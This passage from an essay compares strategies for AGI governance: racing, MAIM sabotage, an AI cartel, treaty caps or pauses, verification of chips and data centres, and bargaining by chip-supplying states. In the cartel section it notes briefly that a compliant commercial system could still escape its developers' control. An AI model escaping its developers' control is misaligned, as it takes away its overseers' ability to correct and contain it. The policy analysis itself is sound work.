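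Jackson concludes that a country could lose the race to AGI and still do better in the long run. As an invented example, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. The leader loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, for a net gain of 60. A more careful rival starts two years later but loses only 15 a year, for a net gain of 85. The rival's total overtakes the leader's 6.8 years after the leader starts.

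That result depends on the benefits staying level. If each country's benefits and losses doubled every year from the time it started, the rival would never earn more than about 35 per cent of what the leader earned in the same year. Jackson's argument is therefore strong if AI behaves like earlier technologies but weak if AI quickly produces better AI.

The damage may also cross borders, since a careful country can still suffer when another country's agents bring down shared software or a foreign supplier. Jackson sees this as another reason for resilience, and he wants companies, cities and individuals to contribute as well as national governments. His four scenarios lie between great abundance and human extinction, and resilience would not help much against extinction.

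### An AI cartel

Most contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues doubt that traditional arms control would work for AGI. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspectors do best when they can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and the technology is confined to a small part of the economy. A uranium enrichment plant is easy enough to recognise, but the same AI model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. Inspectors who saw enough to tell the difference would also learn military and commercial secrets.

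Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable. Members might put verifiable watermarks on military systems, run them on separate hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved products, help with the cost of compliance and keep non-members out of valuable markets.

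Armed forces would have to give up some advantages. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly because commercial models improve so quickly. Separate military systems might improve more slowly, and an army that wanted to surprise its enemy would prefer not to label its weapons. The paper replies that rivals share an interest in knowing what they face. That interest may be enough to prevent cheating over weapons already in use, but the reward for cheating would be much greater with a secret project that promised a decisive advantage.

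The cartel proposal also assumes that danger comes mainly from military use. But an ordinary commercial system could meet every standard for civilian AI and still escape its developers' control.

### Treaties that cap or pause development

Katzke and Futerman draw on Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work on dual-use technology. They agree that a treaty on all AI would fail, but they are more hopeful about one on superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which inspectors could recognise, and they argue that nothing else in the economy would depend on the project until it succeeded.

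That described AI better in 2024 than it does now. The companies that use AI to speed up their own research also sell products built on the same models, often from the same data centres. A treaty that stopped the research would probably hurt their business too.

States might accept some uncertainty about a rival's compliance if they feared a race enough. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of complying. In the earlier matching game, the threshold was five in six. How good verification has to be depends on the actual payoffs, which nobody has measured.

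Roussel and colleagues' model also favours a pause when both states greatly fear losing control, but neither government accepted a slowdown in 2026.

### How far inspectors could verify chips and data centres

Large sites are the easiest to monitor. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and visiting inspectors can count the chips. Katzke and Futerman propose adding whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. They also suggest keeping the largest training sites separate from computers that do military work, so that inspectors learn fewer secrets.

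A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive faster. This method can reveal that chips have left the country where their owner registered them, but not what they are computing.

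A cap on training would be harder to check. A treaty might, for example, ban any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might use 40 per cent of that, so 100,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the cap. Smugglers may have brought roughly 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If all of them were H100s and someone connected them, they could reach the cap in about seven months.

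The cap would also loosen over time. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, developers would need only a ninth of the computing to reach the same capability after two years. The hypothetical network of smuggled chips would then need a little over three weeks. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and a low cap would affect many more companies and universities. Recursion might not need an enormous training run if a developer could run thousands of AI systems as researchers on chips it officially used to serve customers.

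Verification can therefore detect a large, undeclared data centre but probably cannot rule out a small or disguised project. A treaty could still be useful if building superintelligence continues to require enormous sites for many years. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a way to enforce a treaty, since few governments would agree to stop without a way to stop cheats. Katzke and Futerman expect less need for force, because a state that understands the dangers would have no reason to cheat unless it thought others were cheating.

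### Options for states outside the two leaders

Most countries can neither win a race to AGI nor sabotage one. They can buy American or Chinese systems, which is quick and fairly cheap but leaves them exposed if the supplier raises its prices or cuts them off. They can also run open-weight models on their own computers, as long as Chinese and American companies keep publishing good ones.

Some countries supply chipmaking equipment or chips that the countries leading in AI need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory used with them. In principle, these countries could ask for guaranteed access to AGI or a say in its rules.

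The countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines have less power to withhold them than it appears. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Threatening to cut off American supply could do these countries more harm than good. They would do better to bargain together, before the leading countries can make these products themselves.

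Jackson's approach suits countries like these because they can become good at managing AI's risks without building the most powerful models. They could also develop inspection methods and host technical talks. The United States and China might accept a method from a third country more readily than one from each other. None of this would protect a smaller country from a state that gained a decisive advantage, so such countries have an unusually strong interest in preventing any state from gaining one.

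### How the strategies compare

A strategy can still have some value if one of these assumptions is wrong, but its main argument becomes much weaker.

| Strategy | AI progress | Catch-up | China | A lead in AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National race | Superintelligence within years | Hard, with tight security | Racing, or soon will be | Decisive |
| MAIM | Superintelligence, over months or longer | Hard | Racing or not, but able to sabotage | Decisive, or leaders think so |
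| AGI Rideout | Any pace that leaves time for countermeasures | Either | Either | Not decisive at once |
| Mutual restraint | Gradual and uneven | Easy enough to avoid falling far behind | Not in an all-out race | Not decisive |
| Highest net benefit | Useful AI with frequent accidents | Possible within years | Either | Useful, but does not compound quickly |
| AI cartel | Military uses are the main danger | Hard for outsiders | Willing to join | Not worth cheating for |
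| Cap or pause | Dangerous superintelligence is possible | Hard without large, visible sites | Would stop if others did | Worth less than avoiding disaster |
| Bargaining by other states | Slow enough for negotiation | Hard without their products | Either | Not decisive before they can bargain |

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, want to turn polarised arguments into concrete plans. Several measures are already common to more than one strategy. A national race, MAIM and a treaty all require better protection for model weights. They also require governments to know where advanced chips are, whether the aim is to deny them to a rival, keep them from terrorists or enforce a cap.

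Stronger cyber defences for power grids, banks and hospitals are central to AGI Rideout, mutual restraint and Jackson's approach, and they would also limit the damage if sabotage under MAIM escalated. Almost every strategy calls for better intelligence on foreign AI. Independent testing of new models would help a government that wanted to race learn how capable its models were, and would help one that wanted to stop decide when to do so. Rendall and colleagues would add safety research, at home and with China.

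Protecting the largest data centres is the main measure on which these strategies conflict. It supports a national race, AGI Rideout and mutual restraint, but heavy protection would weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on, and Beijing could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. A government could begin with hospitals and power grids, which all of these strategies would protect, and explain its plans to Beijing before it fortifies its laboratories.
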